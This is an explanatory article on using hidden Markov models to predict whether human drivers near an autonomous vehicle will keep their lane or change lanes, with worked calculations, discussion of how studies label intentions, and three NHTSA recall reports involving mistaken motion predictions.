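# Hidden Markov models for predicting what human drivers near an autonomous vehicle will do next

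## Why an autonomous vehicle must predict human drivers, and what "intention" means

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model that uses a series of measurements to infer something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. Researchers working on autonomous vehicles use HMMs to estimate what a nearby human driver is about to do, such as keep to the lane, move left, turn or stop. The measurements are the position, speed and sideways motion of that driver's car. Engineers want the estimate early so that the autonomous vehicle can slow down or make room before the other car is in its path.

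Autonomous vehicles share the road with human-driven ones, and this mixed traffic will probably last a long time. In June 2026 a UN standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) expect most vehicles to be human-driven for the foreseeable future.

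Drivers constantly infer one another's intentions from the traffic rules and long experience of how other cars move. No sensor measures what a driver intends, so an autonomous vehicle has to replace that experience with a prediction model that engineers prepare in advance, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Driving Intention Prediction Method Based on Hidden Markov Model*. Radio links between vehicles help only in part, because a car can broadcast its position and speed but not its driver's next decision. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Driving Intention Recognition Model for Highway Ramp-Merging Scene* that the frequent conflicts at highway ramps often stem from misperceived intentions.

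### What it costs to wait for the line

Instead of predicting, an autonomous vehicle could react once another car has crossed the lane line. This would often work, depending on the speed difference and the gap between the two cars.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 120 km/h, and a car doing 80 km/h in the next lane pulls out 30 metres ahead of it. The gap shrinks by 11.1 metres every second, so at those speeds it would close in about 2.7 seconds. If the slower car holds its speed, the autonomous vehicle must slow by 40 km/h before the gap closes. That takes a steady deceleration of Δv²/(2g), where Δv is the speed difference and g is the gap remaining when braking begins.

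| Delay before braking | Distance closed | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 30.0 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 11.1 m | 18.9 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22.2 m | 7.8 m | 7.9 m/s² |
| 3 s | 33.3 m | none | collision |

*Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) caps braking at 6 m/s² in its simulations of cut-ins of this kind. Under that cap, the vehicle in the example can still brake in time after a delay of one second, but not after two. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, a two-second delay would hardly matter, because braking at 0.8 m/s² would still be enough.

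A lane change usually gives some warning before the car reaches the lane marking. In *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) recorded 895 lane changes on a highway at Xi'an in China and divided the process into stages: the driver decides, the car begins to move sideways, a front wheel touches the marking, the whole car is in the next lane, and the sideways movement ends. The median time from the first sideways movement to the wheel touching the marking was 1.6 seconds, and 85.8% of cases fell between 0.2 and 2.5 seconds. According to the paper, most lane-change collisions happen after the wheel reaches the marking. A vehicle that begins to react only then has typically missed 1.6 seconds of visible movement, or almost 18 metres in the example above.

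Simulations also support this, though differences between the driver models complicate the comparison. Alms and colleagues ran several models through a standard cut-in. One of them, the adaptive cruise control model of the open-source traffic simulator SUMO, responds to a lane change the instant it starts. At higher speeds it crashed in 9.9% of the simulated cases, while a model of a human driver taken from the regulations crashed in 26.9%. (The cases cover a grid of starting conditions, many of them extreme, so these figures are not crash rates for real roads.) But two other models with some recognition delay crashed in only 10.4% and 11.5% of cases, and SUMO's lane-change logic also adjusts speeds in ways that the other models do not. A comparison within SUMO provides stronger evidence. When the researchers made its following car take decisions less often, as a stand-in for slower reactions,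 collisions began to occur at longer starting distances.

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways. In the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the system is required to avoid hitting a car that cuts in only if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set reference point in its intrusion, and the time left before a collision satisfies a formula. A manufacturer can meet this rule without predicting the cut-in, by reacting well to movement that has already begun. Predicting it earlier adds safety margin, but the earlier signs are harder to read.

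### Why the indicator does not settle it

Drivers can announce a lane change with a turn signal, but many signal late or not at all. *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) used data from the cars' own electronics to examine 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden. The drivers signalled before starting the change in 59.9% of cases, only after starting it in 32.9%, and never in 7.2%. A vehicle that waited for the signal would therefore have had no advance notice of about 40% of these lane changes.

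Whether a signal comes before or after the start of a lane change depends partly on how the start is defined. Jokhio and colleagues set it at a sideways speed of 0.15 metres per second, or when the car came within 5 centimetres of the line. They had tried higher thresholds, but video showed that some cars were already across the line by the time they reached them. A lower threshold would put the start earlier, so some signals now counted as "before" would count as "after".

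These drivers may have signalled more than most, because they were in instrumented cars with cameras pointing at them, and eleven professional drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes. The earlier American and Chinese studies that Jokhio and colleagues review report signalling rates from about 40% to 92%, and the 92% comes from a study with an observer sitting in the car. In one of the Chinese studies, drivers signalled about 40% of their lane changes when given no instructions and about 65% when told to signal every time. Drivers seem to signal somewhat more often when turning at intersections, but *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* reports that 108 drivers did not signal for 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns.

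When a driver signals, the indicator is useful evidence of intention, but it doesn't show when the manoeuvre will happen. The driver may wait a long time for a gap or never find one. The autonomous vehicle has to infer the rest from how the driver's car moves and what surrounds it.

### Three recalls

Wrong predictions have already led to collisions in fleets on public roads. Manufacturers describe such defects in recall reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and three of these reports concern predicting another vehicle's motion.

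The earliest is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which covers 80 vehicles. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. A vehicle was approaching in a lane reserved for right turns and buses, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The Cruise software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other vehicle then left the right-turn lane, went straight and struck the Cruise car's right rear. The police report put most of the fault on the other driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. According to the longer text in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA suggested the filing as the way to inform the public; Cruise had not planned it as an admission of a common fault. The same text says that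 a software update improved the system's "predictive performance".

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns 444 vehicles and two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo vehicle hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo says its software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move.

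The most recent of the three, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), concerns a car that slowly pulls out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops. Above 40 mph, a Zoox vehicle could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into its lane, plan its path accordingly and be unable to respond in time. If the prediction had included a substantial probability that the car would stop, the planner could have kept a second option open. The recall covers 270 vehicles and follows a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car, in which no one was injured.

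None of these filings identifies the prediction method in use. Cruise mentions a "reflexive planner", but that was the safety feature that triggered the braking. Cruise and Waymo both entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause, and Zoox gave the overconfident prediction as the cause. The cases are therefore not evidence for or against HMMs in particular. They do show that it can be dangerous to expect a manoeuvre that the other driver does not carry out, as the software did in the Cruise and Zoox cases, as well as to miss one that the driver does carry out.

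### Manoeuvre, trajectory, intention

A manoeuvre is a distinct driving action, such as keeping the lane, changing lane, turning or stopping. A trajectory is the car's path together with the time at which it reaches each point. One manoeuvre can follow many trajectories. For example, complete lane changes in Wang and colleagues' recordings took from 1.6 to 20 seconds. An intention is the manoeuvre a driver is about to carry out.

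The recalls illustrate the difference between predicting a manoeuvre and predicting a trajectory. Cruise's software predicted that a driver would turn right, but the driver went straight. Zoox's software predicted that a car would proceed, but it stopped. Both systems predicted the wrong manoeuvre. The error with the towed pickup in Phoenix concerned only the trajectory. The pickup had no intention in any useful sense, because the tow truck determined where it went, so a system that knew every driver's intention could still have made the same error.

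Much of the research on highway driving considers only three manoeuvres. Liu and colleagues and Kılınç and colleagues both ask whether the target vehicle, the car whose driver they want to predict, will change left, change right or keep its lane. The list is short enough for a model to assign a probability to each option. A manoeuvre label gives less detail than a trajectory, because "left" doesn't specify how sharply the car will move or exactly when.

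Researchers working from drone recordings of a motorway infer each driver's intention from what the car did next, because the recordings show the cars from above and not the people inside. The everyday sense of "intention", a state of mind that a person may never act on, is therefore of little use to them.

### How studies label an intention after the fact

Kılınç and colleagues state the rule precisely. They pick a prediction horizon h, from one to six seconds, and give every moment t of a car's recorded track one of three labels:

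- L, if a left lane change occurs between t and t + h;
- R, if a right lane change occurs between t and t + h;
- K, for lane keeping, if no lane change occurs in that period.

If a car changes to the left lane ten seconds into its recording, then with a three-second horizon its label is K (lane keeping) until second seven and L (left change) from then until the change. With a six-second horizon, the label switches to L at second four. At second five, the same driver therefore has a lane-keeping intention under the first setting and a left-change intention under the second, because the label depends on whether the lane change falls within the horizon. Two studies with different horizons measure different things, even when both call the result intention.

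Because the rule labels each moment by what the car does over the next h seconds, a vehicle on the road cannot use it to label the present moment. It is useful only for training a model and checking it afterwards. The last h seconds of every recorded track also get no label, because the car leaves the recording before the full h seconds have passed.

The rule also does not fully fit its purpose, which Kılınç and colleagues describe as inferring an intention before the driver physically begins the manoeuvre. If the line-touching times from Xi'an apply here, a one-second horizon is too short for that, because the typical car would already have been moving sideways for 0.6 seconds when its label changed to L. With a six-second horizon, the label would change more than four seconds before any sideways movement, and perhaps before the driver had thought of changing lane.

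In *Driver Intention identification based on Vehicle Driving State and Driving Behavior Interaction*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues instead used a driving simulator to mark out a separate "intention stage" before each lane change. This stage was longer for changes to the left than to the right, and its length depended roughly linearly on average speed. If drivers behave this way on real roads, any fixed horizon will be too long for some lane changes and too short for others. However, anyone can apply a fixed horizon to any set of recorded tracks without observing the driver.

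Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Lane-change Intention Estimation for Car-following Control in Autonomous Driving*, label whole scenes instead of single moments. A scene lasts as long as the target vehicle has the same neighbours. It ends when the target crosses the line into the gap beside it, overtakes the car at the front of that gap or drops behind the car at the back. Two sets of recordings from US freeways gave 1,090 lane-change scenes and 101,238 lane-keeping scenes, so about one scene in a hundred contains a lane change. The lane-keeping scenes include every driver who wanted to change lanes but did not.

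### Where the label and the driver part company

A driver stuck behind a lorry may want to move into the left lane but find it full. Wang and colleagues, who call such cases failed lane changes, filmed the people in their test car and could identify these cases from eye and head movements, the indicator and the traffic situation. The rule of Kılınç and colleagues labels this driver K (lane keeping) as long as no lane change follows within the horizon. That label describes the car's movement correctly but misrepresents what the driver wants. It also affects what a model learns, because a car that edges up to the line and waits there enters the training data as an example of lane keeping. When each scene is a separate example, a driver who lets two gaps pass and takes the third produces two examples of lane keeping and one of a lane change.

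The blocked driver matters to an autonomous vehicle in the left lane because that driver may change lanes as soon as a space appears, and the autonomous vehicle may be the one that opens it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) treats lane changes as depending partly on whether other vehicles cooperate or refuse. K is a forecast only of what happened in the actual traffic, so it does not cover what the same driver would have done with more room.

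Drivers sometimes start a lane change, for example by indicating or moving towards the lane, and then cancel it. A coding scheme for driving errors in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* calls this an interrupted lane change. If the car turns back before crossing the line, the rule labels it K throughout, even for the second or so when an observer would have said it was changing lane. If a model predicted a left change at that moment, the prediction counts as a false alarm. This is harsh, but there is some justification for it. The car in Zoox's filing also began to come out and then stopped, and the robotaxi's prediction that it would keep coming was wrong. However, the label doesn't record the attempt, and a driver who has just tried once may try again.

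If the car does cross the line and then returns, the track contains a left change followed by a right change. If both fall within the same horizon, the conditions for L and R hold at the same moment, and the rule as stated gives no way to choose between them. This is hardly possible with a one-second horizon but can happen with a six-second one.

Inattention produces the opposite error. When a tired or distracted driver drifts left over a dashed line, the preceding seconds are labeled L, a left-change intention, although the driver intended nothing. A drift that stops short of the line is correctly labeled K. Telling a drift from a deliberate change is hard even for equipment inside the drifting car. The European Commission's *Commission implementing regulation EU 2021/646* (2021) acknowledges that it is particularly difficult for current technologies to determine whether a driver is crossing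 a dashed marking on purpose. It therefore requires emergency lane-keeping systems to warn at dashed lines, but does not require them to steer. For a vehicle alongside, the label may be good enough in the first second, because a drifting car takes up the same space as one that is changing lanes. After that the two probably differ, because a driver who notices the drift may swerve back, and a predictor trained on these labels has no separate category for that.

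Some drivers decide late, perhaps because a gap opens or the car in front brakes. Suppose a driver decides two seconds before the line and the horizon is six seconds. All six seconds are labeled L, although the driver had not yet formed that intention during the first four. No model could have detected it from the car's movements during that time, so a low score on those four seconds doesn't show that the model is bad at inferring drivers' intentions.

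The indicator is least dependable in these cases. An NHTSA report on 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes, nearly all of them near-crashes, found that 85% of drivers signalled when they had planned a move to the left and only 24% when they had not. These were dangerous events, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary driving. The unplanned changes were mostly attempts to avoid a crash ahead, and the warning signs were in front of the car: a slowing vehicle, a shrinking gap, and space in the lane to the left.

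## How a hidden Markov model infers an intention, step by step

A single movement towards the lane line often isn't enough to show that a lane change is starting, so an HMM combines each new measurement with the earlier ones and with the rates at which drivers switch between manoeuvres.

The theory goes back to *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* by Baum and Petrie (1966). Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed it at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. In the 1970s, speech recognition researchers began using it to infer the hidden words from the recorded sound. The method spread quickly after Lawrence Rabiner of Bell Labs published a tutorial in 1989, and by the early 1990s it was the preferred technology for recognising speech, as Rabiner recalls in *First-Hand*.

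### The parts of the model

An HMM has four parts. For lane changes, Kılınç and colleagues define them as follows:

- The hidden states are the three intentions K (keep), L (left) and R (right). Iₜ stands for the state at time step t.
- The transition matrix A contains the probability of going from each state to each state in one time step. Its entry a(K→L), for example, is the chance that a driver who intends to keep the lane at one step intends a left change at the next. Each row of A adds up to 1.
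- The emission model B gives the probability of each possible measurement in each state. Oₜ stands for the measurement at step t, and b(L, Oₜ) is the probability of that measurement if the driver intends a left change.
- The initial distribution π gives the probability of each state before the first measurement. Kılınç and colleagues set it to 1/3 for every state, so that only A, B and the measurements shape the result.

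The emission model, B, gives the probability that a car will drift if its driver intends to change lane. The autonomous vehicle uses Bayes' rule to work out the reverse, the probability that the driver intends to change lane if the car drifts. For a continuous measurement such as sideways speed, B is a probability density, which engineers can build from a mixture of bell curves or derive from a classifier.

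The numbers in A mean little without the length of the time step. Kılınç and colleagues use recordings with 25 frames per second. With a three-second horizon, the label L lasts for about 75 frames before a lane change, so the chance of staying in L from one frame to the next must be around 74/75, or 0.987. If the model took one step per second, the same driving would give a label that lasts about three steps, and the chance of staying would be nearer 0.67.

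### Two assumptions

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, call the model's two simplifying assumptions the Markov assumption and output independence.

Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the present one. Once the present state is fixed, neither earlier states nor earlier measurements change the odds:

P(Iₜ | I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) = P(Iₜ | Iₜ₋₁)

In a hidden Markov model with fixed transition probabilities, a driver who has just decided to change lane is as likely to drop that intention in the next step as one who has been waiting for five seconds.

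Under output independence, each measurement depends only on the state at that moment:

P(Oₜ | I₁, …, Iₜ, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) = P(Oₜ | Iₜ)

A drift is then equally likely at the start of a lane-change intention and near its end, whatever the car did one step earlier. Successive measurements are still related, but only through the state. A drift now raises the probability of "change left" now and therefore at the next step, which makes another drift more likely.

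Kılınç and colleagues expect both assumptions to hold only approximately in real traffic, but the assumptions make the model very small. With two states and a measurement that has two values, drift or no drift, the model needs only five numbers to describe recordings of any length: one for π, two for A and two for B. Without the assumptions, there are four combinations of state and measurement at every step, and a table of all possible ten-step histories would need 4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 probabilities. The small size also depends on A and B staying the same at every step, even when the state changes. Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, call such a process stationary.

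### The update rule

Suppose that the vehicle already has a probability for each state at step t − 1, based on all measurements up to that step. A new measurement Oₜ arrives, and the vehicle needs the probabilities for step t. Bayes' rule, applied to the new measurement alone, gives

P(Iₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ) = P(Oₜ | Iₜ, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) × P(Iₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) / P(Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Output independence reduces the first factor on the right to P(Oₜ | Iₜ), which is an entry of the emission model. The next factor is the probability of the state at step t before the new measurement. To get it, add up all the ways of arriving in that state. By the Markov assumption, the chance of each arrival is a transition probability:

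P(Iₜ = j | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ a(i→j) × P(Iₜ₋₁ = i | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every state, so it only scales the results to add up to 1. An update therefore takes three operations:

1. Predict: carry the old probabilities one step forward with A.
2. Multiply: weight each predicted probability by the likelihood of the new measurement in that state.
3. Normalise: divide by the sum.

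The old probabilities contain everything the earlier measurements contribute, so the vehicle can discard those measurements. Russell and Norvig point out that the time and memory needed for each update stay constant however long the sequence grows. With three states, the prediction needs nine multiplications per frame, whether the target vehicle came into view one second ago or ten minutes ago.

### Three drifts and a pause

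Suppose a model has only two states, "keep" and "change left", and that at each step the sensors report either a drift towards the line or no drift. The starting probability of "change" is 0.05. The other numbers are:

| Present state | Next: keep | Next: change | Drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Change left | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The car drifts in the first step. The model doesn't need a prediction yet, because π already gives the probability of each intention at this step. Multiplying these probabilities by the likelihoods of drifting gives 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for "change" and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for "keep". The probability of "change" is therefore 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.095) ≈ 0.27.

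The car drifts again. The predicted probability of "change" is the probability that the driver switched to it plus the probability that the driver stayed in it: 0.7308 × 0.02 + 0.2692 × 0.90 = 0.2569. That leaves 0.7431 for "keep". Multiplying each prediction by the likelihood of a drift gives 0.2569 × 0.7 = 0.1798 for "change" and 0.7431 × 0.1 = 0.0743 for "keep", so the probability of "change" rises to 0.1798 / (0.1798 + 0.0743) = 0.71.

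Suppose the car drifts a third time. The predicted probability of "change" is 0.2924 × 0.02 + 0.7076 × 0.90 = 0.6427, which leaves 0.3573 for "keep". Multiplying each by the probability of a drift under that intention gives 0.6427 × 0.7 = 0.4499 and 0.3573 × 0.1 = 0.0357. The updated probability of "change" is 0.4499 / (0.4499 + 0.0357) = 0.93.

Then the car stops drifting for one step. The prediction is 0.0736 × 0.02 + 0.9264 × 0.90 = 0.8352 for "change" and 0.1648 for "keep". Multiplying these by the likelihoods of no drift gives 0.8352 × 0.3 = 0.2506 for "change" and 0.1648 × 0.9 = 0.1483 for "keep". The probability of "change" falls to 0.2506 / (0.2506 + 0.1483) = 0.63.

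The probability of "change" falls from 0.93 to 0.84 in the prediction step, because a driver may give up the lane change at any time step, and then to 0.63 because the car did not drift. A drift is seven times as likely under "change" as under "keep" (0.7 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of "change" by seven, while a step without drift divides them by three (0.3 against 0.9). If the car keeps straight for two more steps, the probability falls to 0.31 and then 0.12. When a driver abandons a lane change, the probability of "change" therefore stays above one half for one step after the drifting stops.

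Textbooks differ on the first step. Jurafsky and Martin apply π directly to the first measurement, as above. Russell and Norvig place π one step earlier and predict before they use any measurement, which would give 0.32 after the first drift instead of 0.27. By the third drift the two conventions give 0.94 and 0.93.

The choice of π itself matters more. If both states start at 0.5, the two-state equivalent of the even start in Kılınç and colleagues' model, a single drift raises the probability of "change" to 0.88. After three drifts it is 0.98, only five percentage points higher than with a start of 0.05. Few drivers are about to change lane at any given moment, so an even start makes the estimates least trustworthy in the first few frames after a car comes into view.

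### What a single step would give

A classifier that uses only the latest measurement, with the same likelihoods and a prior of 0.05 at every step, gives a probability of 0.27 for each drift, however many came before. For the step without drift, it gives 0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.02. The table compares this classifier with the HMM and with a third method, which multiplies the likelihoods from all the steps but assumes that the driver's intention never changes.

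| Measurement | HMM | Latest step only | All steps, fixed intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Drift | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Drift | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| No drift | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

If the vehicle reacts when the probability of "change" passes one half, the one-step classifier never triggers a reaction. Lowering its threshold to 0.25 would make the vehicle react to every drift, and lane-keeping drivers in this example drift in one step out of ten. The HMM's probability passes one half only after two drifts in a row, which a lane-keeping driver produces in a given pair of steps with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Waiting for the second drift delays the reaction to a real lane change by one step.

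The fixed-intention method looks almost as good as the HMM over three drifts, but it fails on longer recordings. Suppose the car first travels for 20 steps without drifting. Each of those steps divides the odds of "change" by three, so it would then take 13 drifts in a row to bring the probability above one half, and by then the car would probably be in the next lane. In the HMM, the small chance of switching from "keep" to "change" at each step stops the probability from falling below about 0.01, however long the car goes without drifting. Three drifts then raise it to 0.17, 0.59 and 0.89. Because the driver can also switch back to "keep" at any step, no number of drifts raises the probability above about 0.98.

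The one-step classifier is a weak comparison for the hidden Markov model. A classifier given the last two seconds of measurements would also tell one drift from three, but engineers would have to choose the window's length and train the classifier on whole histories. Kılınç and colleagues give the difficulty of training on a growing history as a reason for using the recursive rule.

### Three algorithms for three questions

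Jurafsky and Martin follow Rabiner's tutorial in dividing work with HMMs into three problems, each solved by a different algorithm. The forward algorithm computes how likely a sequence of measurements is under the model, the Viterbi algorithm finds the sequence of hidden states that best explains those measurements, and the Baum-Welch algorithm estimates the numbers in A and B.

The forward algorithm is the update rule without the division. For each state it keeps the joint probability of being in that state now and of having produced all the measurements so far. After two drifts, four histories are possible in the example:

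| States at the two steps | Calculation | Probability with two drifts |
|---|---|---|
| keep, keep | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.00931 |
| keep, change | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.7 | 0.00133 |
| change, keep | 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.1 | 0.00035 |
| change, change | 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.90 × 0.7 | 0.02205 |

The probabilities of the four histories add up to 0.03304, the total probability of seeing two drifts. The histories that end in "change" account for 0.02338 of this, and 0.02338 / 0.03304 is 0.71, as before. The forward algorithm computes these sums without listing the histories, which is essential for longer recordings. With three states and 100 frames (four seconds of driving), there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 48 digits, but the algorithm needs only roughly 900 multiplications by transition probabilities.

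The total, 0.03304, is useful for comparing models because the model that gives the measurements a higher probability explains them better. But the total shrinks with every step. If each frame multiplied it by about 0.3, at 25 frames per second it would be too small for a computer's standard number format after roughly 24 seconds. Normalising at every step avoids this. Rabiner lists a scaling procedure among the contributions that Bell Labs researchers made in the 1980s.

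The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable history. At each step it keeps only the most probable route into each state and records where that route came from, whereas the forward algorithm adds up all the routes. After one drift, the best explanation in the example is "keep" (0.095 against 0.035). After two it is "change, change", so the second drift also revises the estimate for the first step. This is useful for dividing a finished recording into manoeuvres, but a moving vehicle gains nothing from a corrected account of the previous step. Its planner also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, which a single best history omits. After the pause in the example, the best history is four steps of "change", but the probability that the driver still intends to change is only 0.63, and a planner that received only "change" would have no reason to prepare for the other 37%.

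The model can also use later measurements to revise the probability of an earlier state, which Russell and Norvig call smoothing. When the car first drifted, the probability of "change" was 0.27. Given all three drifts, the probability that the driver already intended to change at the first one is 0.88. The later figure is the better estimate, but the vehicle would have to wait two more steps to get it. On the road, the vehicle can use filtering, which gives the probability of the present state based on the measurements so far. The forward algorithm with normalisation computes this probability.

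The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates A and B from recordings without labeled states. It starts with a guess for all the probabilities, then runs the forward algorithm and a matching backward pass to get the smoothed probability of each state and each transition at every step. It treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The new estimate of a(K→L) is the expected number of moves from K to L divided by the expected number of moves out of K, including those from K to K. The algorithm re-estimates B in the same way, then repeats the process with the new estimates until they barely change.

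One round on the three drifts in the example would raise the chance of switching from "keep" to "change" from 0.02 to 0.33. Three measurements are far too few for a real application, which would use thousands of recorded sequences. Even then, Jurafsky and Martin warn, the starting guess matters a great deal in practice. The algorithm also looks for states that make the measurements probable, and these need not match "keep" and "change left". They might instead separate fast cars from slow ones.

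If the recordings are labelled, engineers can estimate the probabilities by counting. When 200 out of 10,000 steps labelled K lead to a step labelled L, a(K→L) is 0.02. Kılınç and colleagues have labelled data and take their transition probabilities directly from it. With or without labels, engineers estimate A and B before the vehicle sets off. On the road, both are fixed and only the forward algorithm has to run.

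### Projecting the state several steps ahead

The prediction step also works without new measurements, so the vehicle can repeat it to look further into the future. If pₜ is the row of state probabilities at step t, the probabilities k steps later are

pₜ₊ₖ = pₜ × Aᵏ

where Aᵏ is the transition matrix multiplied by itself k times. In the example, the chance that a driver in "change" is still or again in "change" two steps later is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.812. For a driver in "keep", the chance of being in "change" two steps later is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0376. After the third drift the probability of "change" was 0.9264, so two steps ahead it is 0.9264 × 0.812 + 0.0736 × 0.0376 = 0.76.

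With only two states there is a shortcut. *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains* derives it for a frog that hops between two lily pads. In the long run, the share of time in one state is the chance of entering it divided by the sum of the chances of entering and leaving. For "change" this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 1/6. At every step, the distance from that long-run share shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.88. A present probability p therefore becomes

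1/6 + 0.88ᵏ × (p − 1/6)

after k steps. The table follows two drivers, one just after the third drift and one at the starting probability.

| Steps ahead | From 0.93 | From 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The difference between the two drivers halves about every 5.4 steps. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds, it halves every 1.1 seconds, and by six seconds the sensor readings have almost no effect on the forecast. The forecast of 0.18 is roughly the model's average for all drivers and contains hardly any information about this one. The same happens with more states, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other and the process doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Russell and Norvig conclude that predicting the actual state is hopeless beyond a small fraction of the mixing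 time, which is roughly how long the probabilities take to settle.

The example's long-run share is also unrealistically high. Drivers on a highway don't spend a sixth of their time changing left, and the starting probability was only 0.05. For a long-run share of 0.05, the chance of switching from "keep" to "change" would have to be about 0.005 instead of 0.02. With that value, the four results of the worked example become 0.27, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.62, almost the same as before, but the distant forecast drops from 17% to 5%. An error in A that hardly affects the estimate of the present can therefore make a forecast badly wrong, because there are no new measurements to correct it.

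Aᵏ gives the chance that the driver will be in "change" exactly k steps from now, which may not be what a planner needs. For a driver now in "keep", that chance is 0.12 at ten steps. The chance of entering "change" at some point during those steps is higher, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, because some drivers enter the state and leave it before the tenth step. Kılınç and colleagues avoid this projection by using labels that already describe behavior h seconds ahead. The filtered probability of the present state is therefore the forecast, and they train a separate model for each horizon.

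## Two designs: one model per manoeuvre, or one model whose states are the manoeuvres

The worked example used a single HMM whose hidden states were the intentions. Many researchers instead train a separate HMM for each manoeuvre, much as early speech recognisers had one HMM per word. The autonomous vehicle computes the probability of the target vehicle's recent movements under each model, and predicts the manoeuvre whose model assigns them the highest probability. *A Review of HMM-based Approaches of Driving Behaviors Recognition and Prediction* (Deng and Söffker, 2021) describes systems of both kinds.

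With a separate model for each manoeuvre, the hidden states are phases of that manoeuvre. A model of a left lane change might have four. After training, one phase may match the first sideways movement and another the crossing of the lane line, but nobody assigns these meanings.

The two designs also compute different quantities. If λᵢ is the HMM for manoeuvre i, separate models give

P(O₁, …, Oₜ | λᵢ),

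the probability of the movements if the driver is carrying out manoeuvre i. A single model gives

P(Iₜ = i | O₁, …, Oₜ),

the probability that the driver intends manoeuvre i, given the movements. A planner needs the second quantity, and getting it from the first takes an extra step that researchers often leave out.

### Three models for a Beijing flyover

Liu and colleagues trained three separate models, one each for changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and keeping the lane. Their data came from 3,910 vehicles on a seven-lane, two-way road at the JianGuoMen flyover, a three-level interchange in Beijing where traffic is usually dense. They print raw data for one car, which was moving at only 20 to 28 km/h.

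They cut each vehicle's track to nine steps of half a second. For lane changes, they chose the steps so that the car crossed the line at the ninth. At each step they calculated the car's speed, direction and distance from each of the two lane lines.

They tried two ways of feeding these numbers to an HMM. The first used K-means clustering to sort the measurements into K groups of similar ones, so the HMM received only a group number at each step. The emission model is then a simple table, but a gentle drift and a sharp one may fall into the same group. The second kept the original numbers and described each feature with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves.

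In both versions, the Baum-Welch algorithm fitted one HMM to the tracks of each manoeuvre. The forward algorithm then computed the probability of each test vehicle's track under each of the three models, and the predicted manoeuvre was the one whose model gave the highest probability.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy only as curves, which show which settings helped:

- More clusters gave better predictions, and Gaussian mixtures did better than clusters.
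- Adding bell curves to the mixtures helped within a certain range.
- Adding hidden states also helped.

Accuracy fell at longer prediction times, when the model had to decide earlier. Early movements probably reveal less, but the model also has fewer of them to work with. Three seconds before the end of a track, only three of the nine steps have taken place. The curves don't separate these two effects.

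The researchers then added the relative position of the nearest vehicle in each of eight regions around the target, which improved the early predictions. They improved again when the researchers added the average speed in the neighbouring lane divided by that in the driver's own lane, which makes sense because drivers often change lane to go faster.

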